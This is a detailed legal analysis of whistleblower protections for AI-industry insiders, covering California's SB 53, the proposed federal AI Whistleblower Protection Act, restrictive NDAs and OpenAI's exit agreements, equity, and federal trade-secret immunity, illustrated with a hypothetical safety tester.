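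An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire an AI system at or near the state of the art, by theft or other means. An employee who found that a contractor's stolen password would open the folder containing a model's weights could report it without naming a law or describing an eventual attack. The tester's discovery doesn't fit this definition, because a person who bypasses the safeguards gets dangerous answers from the model but doesn't acquire it. The tester would therefore have to rely on the danger test.

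The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. The employer can be almost any business that pays them for work, so a nurse could report a dangerous diagnostic system at a hospital. The permitted recipients are:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- a member or committee of Congress;
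- a supervisor, or a colleague whom the insider reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem.

The insider needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct is a violation or vulnerability. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, which is a serious weakness for someone whose memo contains a trade secret. The company could argue that disclosing the secret was unlawful, so it was allowed to fire the tester for it. The tester would reply that Congress could not have meant to protect warnings while letting companies punish people for including evidence in them. The bill's text does not settle the point. The tester could reduce the risk by describing the danger without the scores, but that would give the regulator less to check. Section 1107.1 of California's code has no "lawful act" condition.

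The bill has no immunity clause and does not mention trade secrets. Its ban on retaliation concerns the "terms and conditions" of employment or post-employment. The ban clearly covers dismissal and blacklisting, but it is less clear whether it covers a lawsuit against a former employee.

### Enforcing the AWPA

A dismissed insider would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the procedure and burdens of proof that apply to airline whistleblowers. As in California, the insider would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the insider anyway. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the insider had not caused the delay in bad faith, the insider could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case.

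The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, which could mislead an insider. The six-year limit applies to the lawsuit, but a worker must first complain to the Secretary, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days for that. Someone who first complained on day 120 might therefore lose both the complaint and the lawsuit. Congress could prevent this by putting a separate deadline for the complaint in the bill.

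An insider who won their case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including for legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require the insider to go through arbitration before seeking relief.

### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The strongest published criticism of the bill comes from two of its supporters: the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., July 2026), researchers from both groups propose that Congress delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger from AI.

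They make three objections. First, an insider would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, whereas the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees requires only the danger. Second, the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and the term has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law, so courts could take years to define it. Third, an employer could argue that any response, even a cosmetic one, left the insider unprotected.

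The first objection is somewhat overstated. The bill protects reports of conduct that the insider *reasonably believes* to be a violation, so the tester would need only a reasonable belief that the company's response was inadequate, not proof. Forming that belief could still be hard, because companies often restrict information about what they have done. If managers told the tester that "another team is handling it", the tester might have no way to find out whether that was true.

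The phrase also has an understandable purpose. AI developers run tests to find dangers, and a company that finds one, delays the release and repairs the model has done nothing wrong. Congress may reasonably want whistleblowers to report companies that ignore a problem. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that report is accurate, those employees could easily have described a failure to respond.

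But the condition works badly for the first person to report a danger. Suppose the tester finds the biological-weapons problem and tells a manager, and the company fires the tester two hours later. When the tester made the report, the company hadn't failed to respond, because nobody had told it about the danger. Read literally, the bill might not protect that first internal report, so an insider who waited until the company had failed to respond would have better protection than one who reported the danger at once.

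Deleting the phrase would solve this. It would protect some reports about dangers that the company was already handling well, but such a report does the company little harm if the official who reads it agrees that the response was sound. If Congress keeps the phrase, it could at least add that a first report of a danger is protected even if the company has not yet had time to respond.

### Who else the AIWI and CARMA amendments would cover

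Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators. Developers often let researchers from independent organisations test a model before release under an unpaid partnership agreement. These researchers may discover that a developer has reported only its favourable results. The AWPA would stop their own employer from firing them for telling a regulator, but the developer isn't their employer under the bill because it doesn't pay them. The developer could respond by ending their access to its models.

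The proposed definition covers anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. An evaluator could sue directly in federal court if the Labor Department was the wrong place to complain. Courts and agencies have read narrow definitions strictly before. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that the law also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

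The evaluator amendment may be a little too broad. A business customer trying out an unreleased model also has access under a written agreement, so a developer might fear a retaliation claim whenever it ended a customer's access. Lawmakers could limit the definition to people who evaluate, audit or advise on safety.

Three further proposals would widen what the law protects. One would cover reports of violations of state AI laws, including SB 53, which the current bill leaves out because it mentions only federal law. Another would protect insiders who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break a federal law or a state AI law, or who lawfully help a colleague make a report. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

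### Stronger remedies

The bill's double back pay may be worth less than it appears, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity and a court might count only cash. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Take an engineer who receives half in cash, or $278,500, and is out of work for a year. If the court counts only cash, double back pay comes to $557,000 before interest, which equals the engineer's total compensation for the year. If it also counts equity, the award is $1,114,000.

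Courts haven't settled how to treat unvested equity in these cases, and a California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues would expressly include equity in the back-pay clause. This is probably their most valuable remedy for a senior researcher, whose equity may be worth several years' salary.

The amendments would also make it easier to prove a case. If an employer punished an insider within 90 days of a report, a court would presume that the report was the reason, and the employer would have to show otherwise. An employer could avoid this presumption by waiting until day 91, but the ordinary burden of proof would still apply. The amendments would also borrow a California rule that lets the state Labor Commissioner ask a court for a temporary order before the case ends. Under SB 53, the employee can ask for one directly. If retaliation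 threatened a foreign worker's visa, the worker could receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint was pending. Without this permission, a dismissed worker might have to leave the country long before winning a case.

The Labor Department could fine an individual up to $10,000 and an organisation up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Managers who wilfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year. The maximum would rise to five years if they used or threatened force, or if the insider had reported a substantial and specific danger. Almost every report of a lawful hazard would describe such a danger, so the five-year maximum would apply in most of these cases. That seems excessive for a dismissal without violence, and it could make prosecutors and legislators reluctant to support the rest of the package.

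The amendments would forbid employers to use or threaten to use confidentiality agreements to discourage protected reports, but would not give insiders immunity from trade-secret claims. Gitau and colleagues read the existing waiver clause as preventing a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected disclosure. That reading may be too broad, because the clause protects the bill's rights against retaliation and doesn't expressly cancel a contractual duty of secrecy.

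### The tester under both laws

Suppose the tester is a company employee in California and sends the memo to a federal regulator. Under SB 53, the tester is a covered employee, a federal authority is a permitted recipient, and a biological weapon is on the list. The company would probably dispute whether the model's "substantial help" is the expert-level assistance the statute requires. Scores showing that the model performed as well as trained virologists would help the tester's case. The tester's earlier warning to managers also qualifies, so the company could not lawfully fire the tester for that either.

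Under the AWPA, the tester could say that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway, which is strong evidence of a failure to respond. The company might reply that it had added a filter before release, and a court would then have to decide whether the tester could reasonably have believed the filter was inadequate. The company could also argue that disclosing the scores was not a "lawful act".

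Suppose the model helps people build conventional explosives instead. The tester's evidence shows that a novice could follow the model's instructions and bring down a crowded building, killing 200 people. That is four times SB 53's death threshold, but conventional explosives are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other items on the list don't fit either, because a human carries out the attack and the model does not escape anyone's control, so SB 53's danger test doesn't protect the memo. It could if the instructions explained how to scatter radioactive material with the same explosives, since that is a radiological weapon.

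The AWPA would treat the two memos alike, because it asks only about the danger to the public and the company's response.

| Situation | SB 53 | AWPA as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tester reports biological-weapons help to a federal regulator | Protected from retaliation if the help is expert-level | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately and the disclosure was lawful |
| Paid contractor sends the same report | Not protected | Protected on the same conditions |
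| Unpaid outside evaluator sends the same report | Not protected | Protected from their own employer but not from the developer |
| Staff tester reports help with conventional explosives | Not protected by the danger test | Protected on the same conditions as the biological report |
| Company brings a trade-secret claim over any of these reports | No immunity | No immunity |

### The AWPA in Congress

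The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. A stored copy of PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, from July 2026 still showed the bill in committee and listed no activity on it.

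In late September 2026 Grassley, the sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500. This procedure avoids a normal vote, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently did not make it law. The Legal 500 doesn't identify an objector, and it is unclear who, if anyone, objected.

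This attempt was separate from the one on 16 September, when Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. His objection concerned duties on developers, so it isn't evidence that he opposes whistleblower protection.

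A bill that can't pass alone can sometimes pass as part of a larger one. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, describe efforts to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill. The AWPA is not known to have become part of that bill or any other. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Representative Jay Obernolte, a co-sponsor of the AWPA, raised the possibility of combining parts of a broader AI package for a House vote in December. That package could in principle include whistleblower provisions, but Obernolte's sponsorship of both efforts doesn't mean it includes the AWPA.

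The bill will expire if both chambers haven't passed it by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections, so the new bill would go to committees with Democratic chairs, where its support in both parties should help it. Reintroducing the bill would also be the simplest time to change the wording on a company's response and add an immunity clause, because the sponsors could do both without a separate vote on each amendment.

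### Whether federal preemption could remove SB 53's protections

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, but President Trump can't do so by himself. His executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and consider withholding grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it, the state legislature repeals it or Congress preempts it.

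Three proposals in Congress or in circulation there could affect it:

- **The Great American AI Act**, a discussion draft from June 2026, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report criticism of this provision from civil society, AI safety advocates and labour groups.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, a House bill on catastrophic risks, is undergoing revision. Politico's account of the new version, which Lau and colleagues summarise in their November roundup, is that it would preempt only less stringent state AI laws.
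- **A draft bill from Anthropic**, which the company circulated to a few congressional offices in October, would preempt some state AI laws, including SB 53. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language.

The accounts of these proposals do not separately address SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so whether it survives would depend on the final wording. Under the Great American AI Act draft, California could argue that a ban on firing whistleblowers regulates employment, not model development. According to Saxena, the draft leaves in place state rules on the use of AI, as well as general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. A developer could answer that SB 53's chapter applies only to frontier developers and depends on the dangers of their models, so it is neither a general law nor a rule on use. The office of Lori Trahan, the draft's other author, told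 Saxena that the plan would "federalize" California's frontier safety law. If that means replacing the whole statute, California's whistleblower chapter would be removed with it.

The revised FRONTIER Act would be safer for the chapter. If it contained no whistleblower protection, California could argue that its law was stricter there. If it protected fewer people but covered more kinds of danger, a court would find it hard to decide which law was stricter. Anthropic's original draft seems the most direct threat because it reportedly names SB 53, though no member of Congress had introduced it as a bill when Lau and colleagues described it.

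A short clause preserving state laws against retaliation would remove the uncertainty from all three. Without one, Congress could end the tester's protection under SB 53 before voting on the AWPA. Section 1102.5 would probably remain in force as a general employment law, but it protects only reports of violations. The AWPA contains no preemption clause, so an insider could use both it and SB 53 if Congress passed it in its present form.

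## Confidentiality agreements, non-disparagement terms and equity

A whistleblower statute restricts how an employer may treat a worker, but the worker may still be bound by a contract that limits disclosure. A company could therefore avoid a dismissal claim by keeping the tester in the job and suing for breach of the NDA. LawAI warns that companies can use broad NDAs to neutralise a whistleblower statute unless the statute makes those agreements unenforceable. American courts generally let competent adults sign away their rights, and most employees sign these agreements when they join, long before they know of a danger they might want to report.

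A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when every fact behind it is public. If the tester had signed only an NDA, they could still tell a journalist that the company is careless about biological weapons, as long as they revealed nothing confidential.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years of work on governance and safety. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the agreement that the company asked departing employees to sign permanently prohibited them from criticising OpenAI or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity (shares or similar interests they had already earned). An online post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, reproduces a clause against disparaging statements to "any third party", which, read literally,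 includes a regulator.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. He also said he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. He was therefore free to call the company reckless, but not to publish a confidential test result that supported the charge.

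Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity" and that the company had never taken any back. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the same statement, in which he said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked company papers, including an April 2023 document that, according to Business Insider, bears Altman's signature. The signature shows he approved the papers, though it doesn't prove he read the provision.

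Later in May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so other AI companies could still propose the same terms.

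### The complaint to the SEC

The reversal left open whether the agreements had been legal in the first place. On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, about a formal complaint against OpenAI. Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, lists four allegations. Luskin worked for the whistleblowers' law firm, so the list gives their side of the case:

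- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

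Requiring consent is especially harmful because an employee who asks for permission alerts the company before making the report. A month later, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had allowed each disclosure (Grassley, 2024).

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine companies for such agreements even if the companies had since corrected them. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, an AP report carried by ABC News. AIWI knows of no public record that the SEC acted on the complaint, so the alleged violations remain unproven.

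### Refusing to enforce the agreement

When the tester asks a judge not to enforce the NDA on public-policy grounds, the judge weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the report. The result can depend on how much the whistleblower took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a contract claim against an employee who had copied about 11 gigabytes of company files while preparing a fraud case. The court did not decide whether public policy can excuse a whistleblower from a confidentiality agreement, but held that even if it can, the employee would have had to show why she reasonably needed the documents. The tester's short memo seems much easier to defend, particularly if it contains only the scores the regulator needs.

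The public-policy defence is weaker when the hazard is lawful. An employee who reports fraud can cite the law against fraud as evidence of public policy. The tester has no such law and would need to find the policy elsewhere. One possible source is SB 53, which shows that California wants certain employees to report catastrophic dangers. A contractor could cite it too, although the company would reply that the legislature deliberately left contractors out.

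### Making the employee's rights unwaivable

Congress can also prevent employees from signing away their whistleblower rights. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does this for people who report corporate fraud. Under 18 U.S.C. 1514A(e), no agreement or condition of employment can waive the section's rights and remedies, and an employer cannot use an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute to keep the case out of court.

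An employee who reports fraud and loses the job can still bring a retaliation claim, even after signing a general promise never to sue the company. It is less certain whether the employee is protected if the company sues, as is also true under the AWPA's waiver clause. The employee would argue that having to pay damages for a protected report amounts to giving up the right to make it. That is a good argument, and Bullock and Arnold believe the AWPA's wording resolves the problem of NDAs.

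Even on the generous reading, the clause preserves only rights granted elsewhere in the statute. Section 1514A protects reports of fraud and breaches of SEC rules, so it would help the tester only if the company had also misled its shareholders.

### Prohibiting the restrictive term

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any action, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, that impedes a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It applies to both private and listed companies. Gitau and colleagues note that a company can violate the rule even if no employee was kept from reporting.

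In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million for violating the rule. It had made clients sign settlement agreements that required them to keep quiet about their accounts and the agreements themselves. In an earlier case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR had to try to contact employees who had signed its confidentiality statement and tell them that they did not need permission from its top lawyer to approach the government.

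If a company sued an employee over a report to the SEC, the suit could violate the rule, which would give the employee a strong argument for having it dismissed. But the penalty goes to the government, and the rule does not compensate the employee for legal fees.

The rule is also narrow. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) describes it as covering communications about potential securities violations. If the tester's company had assured investors that its models could not help anyone build a biological weapon, the tester could report the scores to the SEC as evidence that the assurance was false. There would probably be no violation to report if the company had warned investors about the danger. The rule also does not protect a memo to a biosecurity official, because it covers only communications with the SEC.

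### Barring any contractual remedy

A legislature can instead bar anyone from enforcing a contractual remedy against a person because of a protected report, as Australia's has done. The company's contract claim then fails even if the NDA is valid and the tester clearly broke it, and the judge does not have to weigh secrecy against public benefit.

Such a bar should also stop a company from using an exit agreement to cancel a whistleblower's shares, since cancellation is a contractual remedy.

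A statutory bar on enforcing contracts against people who make protected reports depends on how the statute defines a protected report. If the report must concern a violation of law, the bar doesn't protect a tester who reports dangerous but lawful conduct. SB 53's contract clause avoids this problem, but only for the employees and catastrophic risks the law covers. A bar that mentioned only contractual remedies would also leave the company free to bring a trade-secret claim.

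### Why an unenforceable term still deters

Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested equity, and a lawyer estimates a 90% chance that a court would stop the company from cancelling it. The expected loss from reporting a danger is then $200,000 plus legal fees, and reporting usually brings no financial gain. For someone in Kokotajlo's position, with most of their family's wealth at stake, even a 10% chance of losing it could be unacceptable.

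Many people never ask a lawyer. Gitau and colleagues argue that the larger group of employees stays silent because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a contract prevents them from reporting. OpenAI's secrecy clause made mistaken beliefs harder to correct, because people who had signed could not openly compare their agreements or ask whether the terms were valid.

The OpenAI episode suggests that a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed the agreement. That may be a slight exaggeration, since *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names three other people who either did not sign or never received it. Some people may also have signed because they did not want to criticise the company, but the terms apparently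 stayed secret for years.

### What the companies now promise

Since 2024, several companies have changed their exit terms or described how employees can report concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. AIWI summarises scores from the January 2026 edition, including one for whether a company has publicly stated that its NDAs and non-disparagement agreements do not prevent safety-related whistleblowing.

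| Company | Published its reporting policy by January 2026 | Score for its statement on NDAs and non-disparagement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 out of 10 |
| Anthropic | In part | 10 out of 10 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 7 out of 10 |
| Meta | No | 0 out of 10 |
| xAI | No | 0 out of 10 |

A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection. It isn't evidence that the company has punished anyone, and employees may have access to policies that outsiders can't read. xAI, for example, reported having a non-public policy (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

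OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) clearly allows employees to raise a lawful hazard inside the company. It lists an "AI Safety Concern" separately from misconduct, so the tester would not need to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. Under the policy, contractors should go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

The policy is less helpful for the memo to a regulator. AIWI reports that the policy recognises employees' right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. If this only restates rights that employees already have by law, it adds no protection for reporting a danger that no law covers. The tester would need OpenAI to promise explicitly not to enforce its NDA against someone who confidentially reports a lawful hazard to an official.

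Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the existing ones. In December 2025 it published part of its reporting policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. AIWI notes that Anthropic describes internal reports of such breaches as legally protected from retaliation, but finds the legal basis unclear. If the release of the tester's model complied with the company's rules, the published part would not cover a report about it. Anthropic also has a fuller internal policy, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records the company's answer that it protects external reporting.

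To enforce any of these policies, an employee would usually have to persuade a court that it was part of the employment contract. Employers often reserve the right to change their policies, which makes this difficult. One of AIWI's main concerns about OpenAI's policy is that its protections against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding.

A policy may be more useful as a defence. If a company publicly promises not to enforce its NDA against safety reports, and the tester relies on that promise before sending the memo, a judge may be reluctant to let the company enforce the NDA. A written release addressed to an individual, like those OpenAI sent in 2024, is a stronger defence, but neither the policy nor the release would restore a lost job.

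### Unvested equity and the Coxon resignation

Unvested equity is equity an employee receives only by staying at the company long enough. Share plans normally cancel it when the job ends, so the company needs no special exit agreement to withhold it.

The engineer in the earlier back-pay example received $278,500 a year in equity. If that came from a four-year grant, losing the job after one year would cost the engineer $835,500 in future equity at a constant share price. If no statute protects the report, the engineer probably has no claim to any of that money, because the company has followed the share plan.

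Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up his unvested equity when he left in September 2026. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he resigned publicly over the danger of AI and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were not acting responsibly. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

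Coxon's case differs from Kokotajlo's. There is no report that Anthropic threatened him or asked him to stay silent, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He warned about the industry's direction and did not claim to reveal a hidden hazard. Giving up his equity may have made him more credible, because he could say he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation.

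His resignation does show how a vesting schedule can affect the timing of a warning. An employee who discovers a danger in the fourth month has a financial reason to stay quiet until equity vests in the sixth, and has the same reason before each later vesting date. Even if the law counted unvested equity as back pay, someone who resigned to speak out would normally still lose it.

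## The federal trade-secret immunity and its limit to suspected violations

Even if a law cancelled every restrictive NDA, the company could still sue an insider for disclosing trade secrets. The insider's main defence would be the DTSA immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress created in May 2016 for people who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking. Someone who confidentially reports a lawful hazard doesn't qualify unless they can connect it to a suspected breach of some law.

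### Where the immunity came from

Before 2016, federal trade-secret law had a narrower exception. It covered reports of a suspected violation only if they went to a government body with "lawful authority with respect to that violation", as the amendment text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website shows. An employee who chose the wrong agency might have had no protection. The exception didn't mention lawyers or cover state trade-secret claims. According to Whistleblower Network News' *"Defend Trade Secrets Act" Signed into Law* (2016), an advocacy group told the committee that whistleblowers faced threats of counterclaims.

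Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed an immunity for people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley sponsored an amendment along these lines, and the Judiciary Committee supported it unanimously in January 2016.

Menell argues for a confidential route to officials and lawyers in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). A whistleblower who has only an ordinary defence must go through an expensive lawsuit to use it, and fear of that lawsuit can stop people from asking a lawyer whether their employer broke the law. The confidential route also does little harm to the owner of the secret, because officials have legal duties to protect trade secrets and lawyers have duties of confidentiality, so competitors should learn nothing.

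Before the immunity, courts recognised a limited right to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, but its scope was uncertain. Some courts required whistleblowers to show that they had handed over only relevant information, which is hard for someone without legal training to judge. The immunity was supposed to spare whistleblowers that judgment by giving them a short list of conditions to meet.

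### The conditions for immunity

The immunity covers any "individual", so an engineer, a contractor and an unpaid evaluator can all qualify, although SB 53's danger test would probably cover none of them. It does not cover organisations. If a non-profit testing group sent a report in its own name, the AI company could sue the group even if the employee who wrote the report was immune.

Under U.S. Code's *Title 18*, the individual's disclosure must meet three conditions:

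1. The individual makes it "in confidence".
2. It goes to a lawyer or, "directly or indirectly", to an official at any level of American government.
3. Its only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The statute doesn't define "in confidence". A private letter marked confidential and addressed to a named official should qualify, but a comment on an agency's public website would not.

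The official no longer needs authority over the suspected violation, so an employee who mistakenly sends evidence of securities fraud to a county prosecutor should still be immune. The word "indirectly" allows for an intermediary, such as the employee's lawyer. Giving the file to a journalist who promises to forward it to a regulator is much riskier, because the employee has then shown the secret to someone who is neither an official nor a lawyer. The immunity also doesn't cover disclosure to foreign officials, so an insider who sends evaluation scores to the UK's AI Security Institute has no DTSA protection.

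An employee who gives a regulator evidence of fraud and also shows it to a prospective employer has a second purpose and probably loses the immunity for both disclosures. Anger at a manager, by contrast, may explain why the employee made the report but doesn't change the report's purpose. The statute has no express rule on motive like the one for federal employees, so a company could still raise the employee's motive.

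The suspected violation can involve any law, civil or criminal, federal or state, and it need not put anyone in danger. Because the violation only has to be suspected, the immunity also protects people who turn out to be wrong. The statute doesn't explicitly require the suspicion to be reasonable, so an honest suspicion might be enough. A court would probably still want some basis for it, since otherwise any employee could claim to have suspected something.

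The statute also protects a person who discloses a trade secret in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding, and this protection doesn't require a suspected violation. If the company fires the tester for warning a regulator about a biological weapon and the tester sues under SB 53, the tester can include the evaluation scores in a sealed complaint without claiming that the model's release was illegal. The tester can also show the scores to a lawyer, because the dismissal is itself a suspected violation of SB 53, but neither disclosure makes the earlier memo immune.

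### Claims the immunity defeats

The immunity covers civil and criminal liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law". It therefore defeats the federal civil claim, the federal charges of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, and their state equivalents. The U.S. Code also provides that its trade-secret chapter does not prohibit a disclosure that meets the immunity's conditions.

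The company may have other claims based on the same facts:

| Claim or action against the insider | Effect of the DTSA immunity |
|---|---|
| Federal or state trade-secret lawsuit over the disclosure | Defeats it |
| Federal or state trade-secret prosecution over the disclosure | Defeats it |
| Breach of an NDA | No express effect |
| Conversion (wrongfully taking or keeping someone's property) | No express effect |
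| Unauthorised access to files or computers | None; the statute expressly preserves liability |
| Dismissal | None; the insider needs a separate retaliation claim |

Whether the immunity also covers claims for breach of an NDA is disputable. Menell writes that Congress wanted to stop companies from misusing NDAs to discourage reports of illegal activity. The immunity would achieve much less of that if a company could recover the same damages by calling its trade-secret claim a contract claim. But Congress wrote "trade secret law", and an NDA claim arises under contract law. An employee has a safer argument in using the immunity as evidence of public policy. Because Congress wanted people to be able to disclose trade secrets when reporting suspected crimes, a judge has a good reason not to enforce an NDA against such a report. The tester can't make this argument nearly as well, because the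 company will answer that Congress chose to protect only reports of suspected violations.

The immunity's wording also covers only the "disclosure" of a trade secret, while a company can sue over how someone acquired it. An employee who opens a file during ordinary work has a good defense to such a claim, but the defense is weaker if the employee emails the file to a personal account in breach of company rules, even if only a lawyer later sees it.

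PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* summarises the related exclusion for illegal acts, such as obtaining material without authorisation. If the tester uses a colleague's password to copy a report and then gives it to the FBI as evidence of fraud, the better reading is that the tester is immune for the disclosure but liable for the unauthorised access.

### The notice in the employment contract

In any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, employers must either describe the immunity or refer to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. The duty also covers contracts with contractors and consultants. It applies to contracts made or updated after the Act became law, which includes almost every contract now in force at an AI company.

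The penalty for leaving out the notice is modest. The employer can't recover extra damages for wilful and malicious conduct, or its legal fees, from an employee who didn't get the notice. Suppose a court finds that a disclosure cost the company $300,000 and that the employee acted wilfully and maliciously. The award could reach $900,000 plus legal fees if the employee got the notice, but no more than $300,000 if they didn't.

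A notice that simply repeats the statute may also discourage reports of lawful hazards. The tester would read in their NDA that the law protects confidential reports of suspected violations, and could reasonably conclude that it doesn't protect other reports.

### How courts have applied it

In September 2016 Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, carried boxes and bags of documents out of the office, sometimes outside working hours. Unum's lawyers had interviewed him a few days earlier in an internal investigation of the company's claims practices. He gave the documents to his own lawyer and refused to return them. Unum sued him for trade-secret misappropriation and conversion.

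In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case. It treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove. A judge can dismiss a claim because of such a defence only if the complaint and a few other permitted sources establish it with certainty. Unum's complaint didn't show what Loftus had taken, whether all of it had gone to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use it for anything else. The court added in a footnote that the violation he suspected "remains unclear".

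The court then ordered Loftus to hand over the documents by the next day, to destroy any copies, and not to give the documents to anyone else without permission. This order was based entirely on the conversion claim. Loftus had admitted that Unum had an arguable case for conversion, and his main answer was that the court would lose its power to hear that claim once the trade-secret claims failed. The court said it could have kept the conversion claim anyway. The case ended in February 2017, according to PacerMonitor, four months after Unum filed it.

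Menell strongly criticised the decision. He argued that an immunity should end a lawsuit at the start, and compared the trade-secret immunity to the qualified immunity of police officers, which the Supreme Court has described as an immunity from suit. Under his approach, an employee would swear that they had disclosed the secret only to a lawyer or official and only to report or investigate a suspected violation. The company could then continue the lawsuit only if it had concrete evidence to the contrary.

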